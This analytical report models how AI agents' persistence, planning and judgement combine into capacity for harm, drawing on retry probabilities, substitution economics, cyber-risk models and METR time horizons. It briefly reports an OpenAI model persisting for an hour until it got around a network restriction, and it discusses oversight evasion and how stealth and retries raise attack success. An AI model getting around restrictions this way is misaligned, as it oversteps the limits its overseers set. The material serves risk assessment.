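# How persistence and planning combine to determine how much harm AI systems can do

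## What do persistence, planning and inventive judgement mean for an AI system?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, using tools to act, receiving the result, and acting again. How much harm an agent could do depends partly on how long it keeps at a task, how well it plans, whether it can find approaches that nobody has used before, and whether it can arrange work in the physical world. These abilities develop unevenly, so a system can be excellent at one and poor at another, and researchers disagree about what such a system could do.

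Two AI agents with the same assignment might respond differently when a network restriction blocks them. One might stop and tell its user, while the other might try one alternative after another, a thousand times over. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports both kinds of behaviour in the company's own models. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, while a new model for very long tasks often kept trying, once for an hour until it found a way around the restriction.

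How much repeated attempts help an agent depends on each attempt's chance of success. If an agent makes a thousand independent attempts, each with a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If none of the approaches within its reach can work, the chance is zero however many times it tries.

### Capacity, propensity and opportunity

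Harmful-action capacity is the most serious harm a system could cause with its tools and access if it or its user tried. Because this definition assumes an attempt, capacity is separate from propensity, which is how inclined a system is to take harmful actions. A model that never does harm on its own still has a high capacity if it competently follows the instructions of someone who wants to do harm.

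Persistence makes capacity and propensity hard to separate in practice. When OpenAI's earlier models stopped at a restriction, the stop alone did not show whether they lacked the skill to get past it or had merely quit. A user can also supply some of the missing persistence with a short program that restarts the agent whenever it stops. But restarting an agent does not keep it on task. OpenAI found that its models remembered their instructions less well over long runs, and trained the new model specifically to remember them better.

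Opportunity is what an AI system's surroundings allow it to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review with over 100 expert contributors, treats capability, propensity and the deployment environment as three separate conditions that must all hold before people could lose control of an AI system. Within the environment, it highlights how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and what permissions it holds. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing can start new machines, while the same model confined to a customer-service chat window cannot.

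Capacity depends on a model's tools as well as the model itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual paper with no measurements, gives the example of an agent restricted to read-only access to a database. The agent can no longer alter the records, but it may still do harm through people or other software that act on what it writes. Some safeguards lower capacity by taking a tool away. Others, such as a monitor that interrupts harmful runs, leave the agent as skilled as before but make it less likely to complete an attempt.

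### The four abilities

**Persistence** means continuing toward a goal through failures and over long stretches of work. Someone who has lost a ring and searches the house, then the garden, then the car is persistent. So is an intruder who tries one well-known weakness on thousands of machines until they find one whose owner never installed the fix. Computer-security specialists also use the word for keeping a foothold in a hacked system, and Bengio and colleagues use it for an AI system's ability to keep operating when people try to shut it down. An agent can work at a task for days without doing either of these.

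An agent can be persistent without wanting anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines agency by behaviour alone, as steering outcomes toward a target despite obstacles. For example, a chess program moves reliably toward checkmate whatever its opponent does, whether or not it wants to win.

**Planning** means choosing and ordering steps in advance, foreseeing obstacles, and revising the plan when the facts change. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives everyday examples, such as travelling from New York to San Francisco, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. A harmful example is a fraudster who decides whom to impersonate, prepares answers to the victim's likely questions, and times the request for a day when the person who would check it is away. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith divides this kind of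 thinking into two parts: a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and the use of that model to pick actions whose outcomes rate highly against some objective.

On his definition, a system that writes out a plan at someone's request but doesn't use it to choose its own actions is not a planning agent. This distinction is sensible for someone worried about AI systems acting on their own. It matters less for harmful-action capacity, which includes what a user could do with the system's help, such as carrying out a dangerous plan it wrote.

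**Inventive judgement** means devising approaches that are not already known and judging which ones are worth pursuing. A cook uses it to invent a sauce and to recognise which of a dozen failures is worth another attempt. An attacker uses it to pick out, from hundreds of oddities in a program's behaviour, the one worth investigating, and to discover from it a type of software flaw that nobody has described.

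An AI system can show invention without showing judgement about which problems matter. OpenAI credits its long-running model with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The result is evidence of invention, but the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed the question decades earlier, and others already knew from his interest that it was worth answering. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that success on a problem somebody else has supplied does not establish an ability to identify important problems or to design a proper test of the answer.

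**Physical-world planning** means arranging materials, equipment, places, people and timing outside computers. Moving house requires it because the van, keys and helpers all have to be there on the same day. A harmful example is building a biological weapon, which Grey and Segerie say takes more than biological knowledge. It also takes laboratory skill, unwritten know-how, controlled materials and equipment, and complicated testing. This kind of planning is harder than planning on a computer because a failed attempt uses up materials and weeks of time, and nobody can restore a laboratory to yesterday's state as a programmer restores a file.

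The boundaries between the four are soft. To choose among possible plans is already to judge which approach is worth pursuing, so a planner with no judgement will produce orderly plans for the wrong thing. Persistence without planning is repetition, and the record of older agents contains a good deal of it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, sorted failed runs by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (a late-2023 version) and o1 (2024), according to what went wrong:

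| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| All failed runs examined | 31 | 32 |

GPT-4's most common fault was to keep going without changing anything. o1 rarely did this, and half of its failures came from giving up. The comparison is rough because o1 solved more of the tasks, so its failures were on harder ones, and both models are long out of date. Still, persisting badly and not persisting enough are evidently separate faults that need separate fixes.

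### Effort, checks and the time horizon

An agent's effort is usually measured by inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. People often count it in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. A user can use it for one long run, in which each step builds on the last, or for many short runs in parallel.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the research organisation METR publishes its measurements of AI agents, distinguishes long tasks from large numbers of short ones. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not amount to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An intruder trying one known weakness on thousands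 of machines is doing many short tasks, which are well suited to sheer quantity of effort. A long task also requires an agent to remember what it has tried and revise its plan.

An agent needs to know when it has succeeded. Some tasks allow a quick, reliable check. For example, an agent trying keys can see whether the lock opens, and one repairing a program can run its tests. With such a check, an agent can make a thousand attempts and keep the one that worked. Otherwise, it has to choose among the results using judgement, which it may lack.

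The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, and its name misleads people. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure, paid professionals to attempt software and research tasks and timed those who succeeded. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks, about eight times each, and fitted a curve to the results:

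p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and because σ(0) is one half, the agent has a 50% chance of success.

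The formula doesn't include how long the agent runs. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours, since according to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This is partly because they often write a program correctly in one go, and an agent that does so can have a long horizon while hardly needing to persist. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, stronger logical reasoning and better tool use. Only adaptation to mistakes has much to do with persistence. A rising horizon is therefore good evidence of growing ability at a certain kind of task, but poor evidence about any one of the four abilities.

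A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length does not necessarily mean that an agent can complete any of them by trying repeatedly. In METR's results for GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of a little over two hours, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks of about that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps where the results are mixed. On the tasks that the agent always failed, a few more similar attempts would probably have added little, although a handful of runs cannot rule out a small chance of success.

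The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and a horizon of about two minutes for one 2025 model at making coffee in the real world. METR's own tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which make the results easy to check. Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information, and much harmful work, like much honest work, involves these conditions.

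### Which abilities does serious harm require?

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities that bear on loss of control, by which they mean AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain:

- agentic capabilities: acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating, using many tools, and reaching goals in spite of obstacles;
- deception: systematically producing false beliefs in others;
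- theory of mind: inferring what people believe, intend and are likely to think;
- situational awareness: using information about itself and its setting, such as the fact that a test is under way;
- oversight evasion: getting round monitoring or disabling it;
- persuasion: convincing people to believe or do something;
- autonomous replication and adaptation: making and maintaining copies or variants of itself.

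They present the list as incomplete, and they state that experts do not agree on exactly what combination or level of these capabilities loss of control would require. They add that capabilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands well. (They also judged, in February 2026, that agents could not yet sustain long autonomous operation. OpenAI's account of its long-running model, five months later, makes that judgement look dated.)

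The first entry combines persistence and planning, so the list doesn't help with a system that is strong in one and weak in the other. The list has no entry for inventive judgement. It also has none for physical work, perhaps because it was written with loss of control in mind and biological weapons are covered elsewhere. It includes deception and oversight evasion as behaviours, which mixes what a system can do with what it is inclined to do.

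Carlsmith's earlier list is shorter and stricter. He was concerned with AI systems that might disempower all of humanity, and focused on systems with three properties at once. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means making plans as described above and carrying them out. Strategic awareness means modelling the world well enough to represent the consequences of gaining and keeping power over people.

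Carlsmith deliberately left persistence out of the triad. He does not assume that planning is continuous or open-ended, so a system that plans a single action can qualify. He also acknowledges in a footnote that the threshold is loose, saying that he has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for the danger and doubts that one exists. Harms short of the disempowerment of humanity presumably require less than the full triad, but we cannot tell from the triad how much less.

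These lists also don't settle how abilities combine. If the strongest ability sets a system's capacity, a persistent agent with mediocre ideas is already a serious danger. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that a narrow skill can have large consequences when it works through a powerful tool or feeds a critical decision. But if capacity depends on the weakest ability, the same agent is harmless wherever the harm requires a laboratory it cannot run. There are positions in between. Grey and Segerie hold that goal-directed behaviour is not dangerous in itself but becomes so in combination with other capabilities, while Sienicki and Sienicki point out that several moderate abilities may add up to effective action in the right arrangement. They write a system's potential for consequential action as a function of capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, but do not specify the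 function. The dispute is over whether it behaves like a maximum, a minimum or some mixture, and whether it takes the same form for a computer break-in as for a biological weapon.

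## When can more of one ability make up for a lack of another?

The structure of a task determines whether a system's capacity for harm depends on its strongest ability or its weakest. Persistence can make up for poor judgement when someone needs any unlocked door on a long street and can try every handle, but not when they have to open one particular safe without setting off the alarm. Basic probability explains the difference, and economists have studied the same question for decades in factories and whole economies.

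### Chains and retries

Many harmful projects are chains, in which every step has to succeed or the whole attempt fails. If a chain has n steps, each with the same chance p of success, and no failure makes another more likely, the chance of reaching the end is pⁿ. For 20 steps at 90% each, this is 0.9^20, or about 12%. An agent that does well at every single step will therefore fail at the whole about seven times out of eight. (Toby Ord's model of AI agents, in which each minute of a task carries the same risk of failure, is a chain of this sort.)

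Now suppose the agent can try a failed step again. The chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Persistence helps an agent far more if it can find the step that failed and retry it. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding each time it tries a step. With up to three tries per step, it completes each step 99.9% of the time and a chain of 20 steps 98% of the time. It does this without becoming more skilled and with little extra work, because most steps succeed on the first try and the whole chain takes about 22 tries on average. An agent that had to start again from the beginning after each failure would need about 30 runs of the chain to reach the same 98%.

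The jump from 12% to 98% assumes that the agent notices its failures, that it can undo them, and that they are independent. The last assumption is the easiest to overlook. Suppose half of the 10% failure rate is bad luck, and the other half comes from steps that the agent cannot do at all. Unlimited retries would eliminate the first kind of failure, but each step would still have only a 95% chance of success, so the whole chain would succeed at most 36% of the time. GPT-5 failed some tasks every time in METR's tests, which suggests that real failures are often of the second kind.

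### One step that needs an unusual idea

Suppose that 19 of the 20 steps are routine and the last requires an idea that the agent has once in a thousand tries. A thousand independent tries give a 63% chance of success, as before, and three thousand give 95%. When the chance of success on each try (p) is this small, the overall chance depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of tries (k), so a hundred tries at 1% also give 63%. An agent with a tenth of the chance on each try can therefore match a better one by trying ten times as often, which is about as well as persistence can replace judgement.

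Persistence can't make up for weak planning when each attempt has no chance of success (p = 0). This could happen if the agent only proposes variations on published methods and none of them can overcome the obstacle.

An evaluator will have trouble telling a zero chance of success from a very small one. If an agent fails a thousand times in a row, the evaluator can only rule out chances above about 0.3% per try with 95% confidence. The chance could still be one in a million, in which case a million tries would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Failure in a modest test is therefore weak evidence about what a much larger effort would do, unless there is a separate reason to think the agent cannot succeed.

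### When a failed try can end the attempt

So far failure has cost only time. But an intruder who guesses wrong may alert the people guarding the system, and an experimenter may destroy the only sample. Let d be the chance that a failed try ends the whole attempt, and let S be the chance of eventual success with unlimited tries. The first try succeeds with probability p. Otherwise, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), the agent fails, survives, and is back where it started with the same chance S as before. So

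S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)·S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

For an idea that comes once in a thousand tries, with a 1% risk of ending the attempt at each failure, S is about 9%. The chance of success is already 6% after a hundred tries and nearly 9% after three hundred. By then the agent has almost certainly either succeeded or been stopped, so allowing a million tries instead of a thousand adds almost nothing.

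The agent's chance of success here depends on the ratio of p, its chance of having the idea on each try, to d, the chance that a failure ends the attempt. Its chance of success rises from 9% to 50% if it becomes ten times better at having the idea, or if each failure becomes ten times less likely to end the attempt. Stealth can therefore make up for a lack of insight where persistence can't, and a defender who notices failed attempts a little more often may gain more than one who makes success a little harder.

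The formula also covers the other two assumptions behind retries, that the agent notices each failure and that it can undo it. If an agent working through the 20-step chain misses one failure in five, and builds on the mistake until the project collapses, then d is 0.2. Each step can then succeed at most 97.8% of the time, and the whole chain at most 64%. The same limits apply if the agent notices every failure but cannot undo one in five of them.

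More tries also can't make up for a poor test of success. Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's ideas works, and its test accepts every idea that works but also 1% of those that don't. The first idea to pass will work only 9% of the time. Generating more ideas doesn't improve those odds, because false successes increase in proportion to the number of tries, so the agent needs a better test.

### How economists describe substitution

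Economists usually express how far one input can replace another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For persistence P and judgement J, with equal weights, it is

output = (½·P^r + ½·J^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity, σ, measures how readily a producer switches between inputs when their prices change. If σ is 2 and judgement becomes 1% more expensive relative to persistence, a producer minimizing costs raises the ratio of persistence to judgement by 2%. Inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

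Take an agent with 100 units of persistence and 1 unit of judgement. The units are invented, since nobody has an agreed scale for either, but they show how much depends on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | P = 100, J = 1 | Persistence doubled | Judgement doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 100.5 | 51 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 57.3 | 32.6 |
| 1 (the Cobb-Douglas function, √(P·J)) | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
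| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| 0 (the weakest input decides) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The same lopsided agent has high output in the top row and low output in the bottom row. At σ = 0.5, doubling its persistence barely increases its output, and no amount of persistence would raise that output above 2.

Any σ below one implies such a ceiling, but the ceiling can be far above what an agent currently produces. When σ is 0.9, the ceiling is 512, while the agent in the table produces about 7.5 and could still gain a lot from more persistence. So even if persistence and judgement are technically complements, extra persistence could keep making an agent more dangerous for years. Anyone who argues that a weak ability will hold a system back needs to show that the ceiling is low, not just that it exists.

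When σ is one or less, an agent with no judgement produces nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki object to building this property into a general model of AI risk. If a model multiplies capability, autonomy, persistence and other factors, a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero, and they argue that this assumption must be justified for each route to harm. For example, a single action can cause lasting harm even if the system stops running immediately afterwards, so that harm requires no persistence.

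A single σ probably doesn't describe a whole task, either. When successes are rare and failures are harmless, only the product of the number of tries and the chance of success per try matters, as in the Cobb-Douglas row. Once failures can end the attempt, persistence becomes a steadily worse substitute for judgement as the number of tries grows, until another try adds nothing. For example, an intruder might be able to make up for poor judgement quite well with persistence over the first fifty tries, but hardly at all after the five-hundredth.

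### O-rings, weakest links and best shots

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of wages and national income on the chain. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the temperature at launch made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model, a product requires n tasks, and each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's efforts on average. Leaving out capital, expected output is

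n·B·q₁·q₂·…·qₙ

where B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly.

Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a single chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good chef. He also assumes that workers' mistakes are independent and that a firm can run the whole process as many times as it likes.

Because the qualities multiply, an improvement in one task helps more when the others are more likely to succeed. Suppose a chain has nineteen routine steps that each succeed 90% of the time and one hard step that succeeds 10% of the time. Raising the hard step to 20% adds a little over one percentage point to the chance of finishing. If the routine steps each succeed 99% of the time, the same improvement adds about eight points. A modest advance in a system's weakest ability could therefore matter much more in a later system than in an earlier one, because the later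 system's other abilities have improved.

Kremer assumes that quantity can't substitute for quality, but this fails for an agent that can retry, because more tries raise q, the quality of its work on a task. In his variant with successive stages, workers notice a defective item and stop working on it, but the item is still lost. The best workers end up at the late stages, where a mistake destroys the most accumulated value. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. By the same reasoning, a criminal group with one expert and plenty of software that can keep working would save the expert for the late steps.

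Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, also describes foolproof work, in which two mediocre workers provide as much effective labour as one excellent one. Sending fraudulent messages in bulk is close to foolproof work, since a clumsy message to one person does not spoil a better one to somebody else. Staying unnoticed for a month inside a single well-guarded network is O-ring work, because one mistake can ruin the whole effort.

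A person or AI system can also supply an ability that another lacks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model production as a sequence of steps in fixed proportions, so more of one step cannot make up for less of another (σ = 0). A firm can give each step to a person, to a person helped by AI, or to AI as part of an unbroken run of AI steps. The paper shows that a firm may do best to give AI a step that people do better, if that step falls in the middle of such a run. So a firm can substitute AI for a person on a step even when it cannot substitute one step for another. A persistent agent with poor judgement is more dangerous when a person will take over the one step that needs judgement than when it works alone.

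Hirshleifer (1983) studied how individual efforts combine into something a whole community shares in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Economists had normally added the efforts up, but he pointed out that sometimes the smallest effort determines the result, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, and sometimes the largest does, as when anybody's effort might win a single overwhelming prize.

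Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these cases to computer security and illustrates them with the defence of a city. The city's safety might depend on the sum of the builders' efforts on a single wall, on the lowest point of a wall, or on the highest of several walls. In his model, adding people makes a system more reliable when reliability depends on their total effort, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest effort.

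A company may have to keep a thousand machines secure, but an intruder who is content with any of them needs only one success. The agent described earlier has a 9% chance of succeeding against one target before someone stops it. If it can try ten separate targets, and being caught at one does not alert the others, its chance of at least one success is about 61%. With 25 targets it is about 91%. The risk of being caught, which made persistence useless against one target, therefore does little to protect the group.

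How a harm combines efforts therefore depends partly on what the attacker will settle for:

- **Any victim will do.** Ransomware and fraud mostly belong here. Each attack may still be a chain, but the attacker can run it against many victims, and the damage adds up across them.
- **One particular victim.** An attack on a chosen power company offers few fresh starts, and each failure can put the defenders on guard. The chain and the exposure formula apply with full force.
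- **A chain of unlike steps.** With a biological weapon, a surplus of knowledge does not obviously cover a shortage of laboratory skill or materials. If many separate groups try, however, the world's risk follows the most successful group.

An attack on one target is only as strong as its weakest step, but an attacker who can try many targets needs only its best attempt to succeed. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* describes a similar mixture in a model of national income. Its production chains are as strong as their weakest link, but consumers can easily swap one finished good for another, so the most productive makers matter disproportionately.

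Cost matters as well as the number of targets. In Varian's model of a contest between an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up when the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. When the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make its full effort and the attacker keeps attacking. An AI agent that lowers the cost of sustained effort could move a target from the first situation to the second, even if the agent is no cleverer than earlier attackers.

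### Putting numbers on a harmful chain

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines these structures in a model of cyber risk. The model multiplies the chances of success for the steps an attack must complete. Where either of two ways in would be enough, with chances of success p₁ and p₂, it uses 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The expected annual harm from each type of attack is the number of attempts per year times the chance of success times the damage per success.

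In an illustrative calculation by Anterola and colleagues, a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, adds $67.9 billion of harm a year. Low-skill, high-volume attacks account for $49.65 billion of this. The split is not a finding, because they set the inputs themselves and fitted the baseline to an outside estimate of total cybercrime, but it does show how expected harm and harmful-action capacity can differ. In their calculation, a successful theft of login details by a fake message causes $10,000 of harm and a national-scale compromise causes $10 billion. Millions more of the low-skill attacks would greatly raise the yearly total without making the worst thing the system could do any worse.

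They multiplied estimates for the phases of an attack on a company's network and got an 8.4% chance that the whole attack would succeed. They leave open how to reconcile this with tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack of this kind in six runs out of ten.

Part of the gap may exist because the test used a fixed way in. Treating that phase as certain to succeed raises the product to about 14%. Ten runs are also very few, and an earlier evaluation found three completions in ten. Still, the comparison suggests that multiplying phase estimates underrates an agent that notices its failures and tries again, if each estimate assumes a single attempt. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 60% completion rate would mean about 98.4% reliability at each step, including any retries. Relying on the simulation may lead to overrating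 the agent, because a test range does not directly measure success against real organisations.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this type. Nine security experts estimated how AI of various strengths would change the numbers in one of them, and language models playing the part of experts made such estimates for all nine. In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time increased total risk. No single factor dominated, as AI increased the number of attackers and attempts in some scenarios and the chance of success or the damage in others.

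This is evidence that informed people expect AI to help with both quantity and quality, but it doesn't measure how far quantity replaces quality. The human experts also disagreed far more about amounts, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

### An attempt to measure an elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measured something related. They estimated σ, which describes how easily thinking can replace computing power in AI research, to learn what would happen if AI systems could do the thinking while the supply of research hardware stayed fixed. If σ is below one, the fixed hardware caps research effort, however many AI systems do the thinking. If σ is above one, there is no such cap, although progress may still slow down because new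 ideas become harder to find.

Their method follows from the definition of elasticity. A cost-cutting developer's ratio of research compute K to staff H should respond to wages w and the price of compute r according to

ln(K/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

so the slope of the line is σ. They collected 27 yearly observations on four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the developers had moved heavily towards it. The slope came out at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

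Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, meaning research compute divided by the compute used to train models. They did this because a researcher may need an experiment nearly as large as the largest models to find out whether an idea works in them, and those models keep growing. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in which extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing.

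Both results come from the same developers over the same years. Compute became cheaper per unit, but the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because each experiment needed so many more units. Over the same period, labour's share of spending fell. If we count compute as the input, the developers shifted their spending towards something that was getting cheaper, as people do with substitutes. If we count experiments as the input, they spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as people do when they can't manage without it.

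It isn't obvious which account is right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for raw compute, but adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate, which they acknowledge should not have happened if that version were correct. The version with experiments also has a serious weakness because, for lack of data, they assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every developer in every year. The number of experiments therefore never varies, and the estimate comes entirely from changes in headcount. They concede that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed.

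The raw-compute result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as giving similar results, but one that calculates these prices differently lowers the estimate from 2.58, which indicates substitutes, to 0.89, which indicates complements. More recent theory has not settled the matter either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements and leaves a full account of compute's roles to future work.

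Anyone who measured how far persistence replaces judgement would face the same choice of units, and different units could give opposite results from the same records. Persistence gets cheaper per token whenever AI developers cut their prices, but it might be getting more expensive per serious attempt on a well-defended target, if each attempt needs a longer run than the last.

### What substitution requires of a task

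No one appears to have measured the elasticity of substitution between persistence and judgement, or between any two of the four abilities, for a harmful task. A claim that one will make up for another has to rest on features of the task, and five of them matter most:

- **A working approach within reach.** The agent must have some real chance of producing it. A known flaw in unrepaired software meets this condition by definition, while a defence that nobody has ever beaten may not.
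- **Variety among the tries.** A thousand copies of one model may make the same mistake a thousand times. Different models, different instructions, or records of what has already failed could make later tries differ from earlier ones.
- **A cheap check.** A quick test of success has to be more accurate when good ideas are rarer. If one idea in a million works, a test that wrongly accepts one bad idea in a thousand will leave the agent with about a thousand false successes for each real one.
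- **Failures that the agent can survive.** It must be able to undo a mistake, or start afresh elsewhere, and avoid attracting attention. This depends as much on the defenders as on the agent.
- **Enough time and money.** A thousand tries of a minute each take 17 hours. A thousand tries of two weeks each, one after another, take 38 years, and running them side by side would mean paying for many laboratories at once.

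Persistence can fail on a task that meets four of these conditions but not the fifth. A burglar guessing the combination of a bank vault can vary his guesses, can tell for certain whether each one works, and knows that some combination will open the vault, but he has only until morning to find it.

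## How long can AI systems keep working, and does extra effort keep paying off?

AI agents can now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizons, which have grown from a few minutes to many hours in three years. But a horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can complete in a single run of limited length. We need evidence from repeated runs and simulated network attacks to find out what an agent gains from working longer or trying again.

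### METR's series

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. Kwa and colleagues list some typical ones: recognising which of four files is a shell script takes a person 3 seconds, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes 8 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it.

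METR reads a model's horizon off the curve it fits to the results, and it can do so at any success rate. The 80% horizon is

h · (1/4)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.8, it is about 18%.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% | 95% interval for the 50% horizon | Release |
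|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 min | | | 1.6–6.9 min | Mar 2023 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 15 min | 25% | 32–106 min | Feb 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | | | 2–8 h | Aug 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 17% | 2.7–10.4 h | Nov 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 19% | 3.3–13.6 h | Dec 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 10% | 5.3–60.6 h | Feb 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 90 min | 23% | 3.9–11.6 h | Feb 2026 |
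| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 16% | 3.1–12.8 h | Mar 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 18% | 8.5–55.1 h | Apr 2026 |

The 50% values for the first three models come from METR's January update (2026), which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks. The 15-minute value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the older suite. The other rows come from METR's data file, as reproduced in October 2026 in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source.

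Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using the larger suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. These rates depend on which tasks are in the suite. When METR changed the tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by more than half.

The 80% horizons have grown less evenly. Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon is only four minutes longer. Which figure matters for harm depends on how many chances an attacker gets. An attacker who needs only one success in many tries can work with a success rate of 50% or much less, but an attacker with a single chance needs 80% or more.

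### How firm are the numbers?

METR corrected its time-horizon estimates in March 2026 because its fitting program had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

In a note on the mistake, METR (2026) tried nearly a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons up to 35% lower and 80% horizons up to twice as high. With the standard curve, better performance can also lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve became steeper because it no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks, and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

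The tasks are a bigger source of uncertainty. Excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR has timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the rest. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, including the one for Mythos Preview.

An agent's time horizon also depends on which humans METR compares it with. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The agents' performance matched the contractors' times better. A horizon of several hours therefore means several hours of work for a capable newcomer, and perhaps much less for someone who knows the system.

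Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by the same factor doesn't represent the same gain in ability each time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each task is for AI agents and compared this with the time people need. Difficulty barely rose across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, then climbed steadily for longer ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

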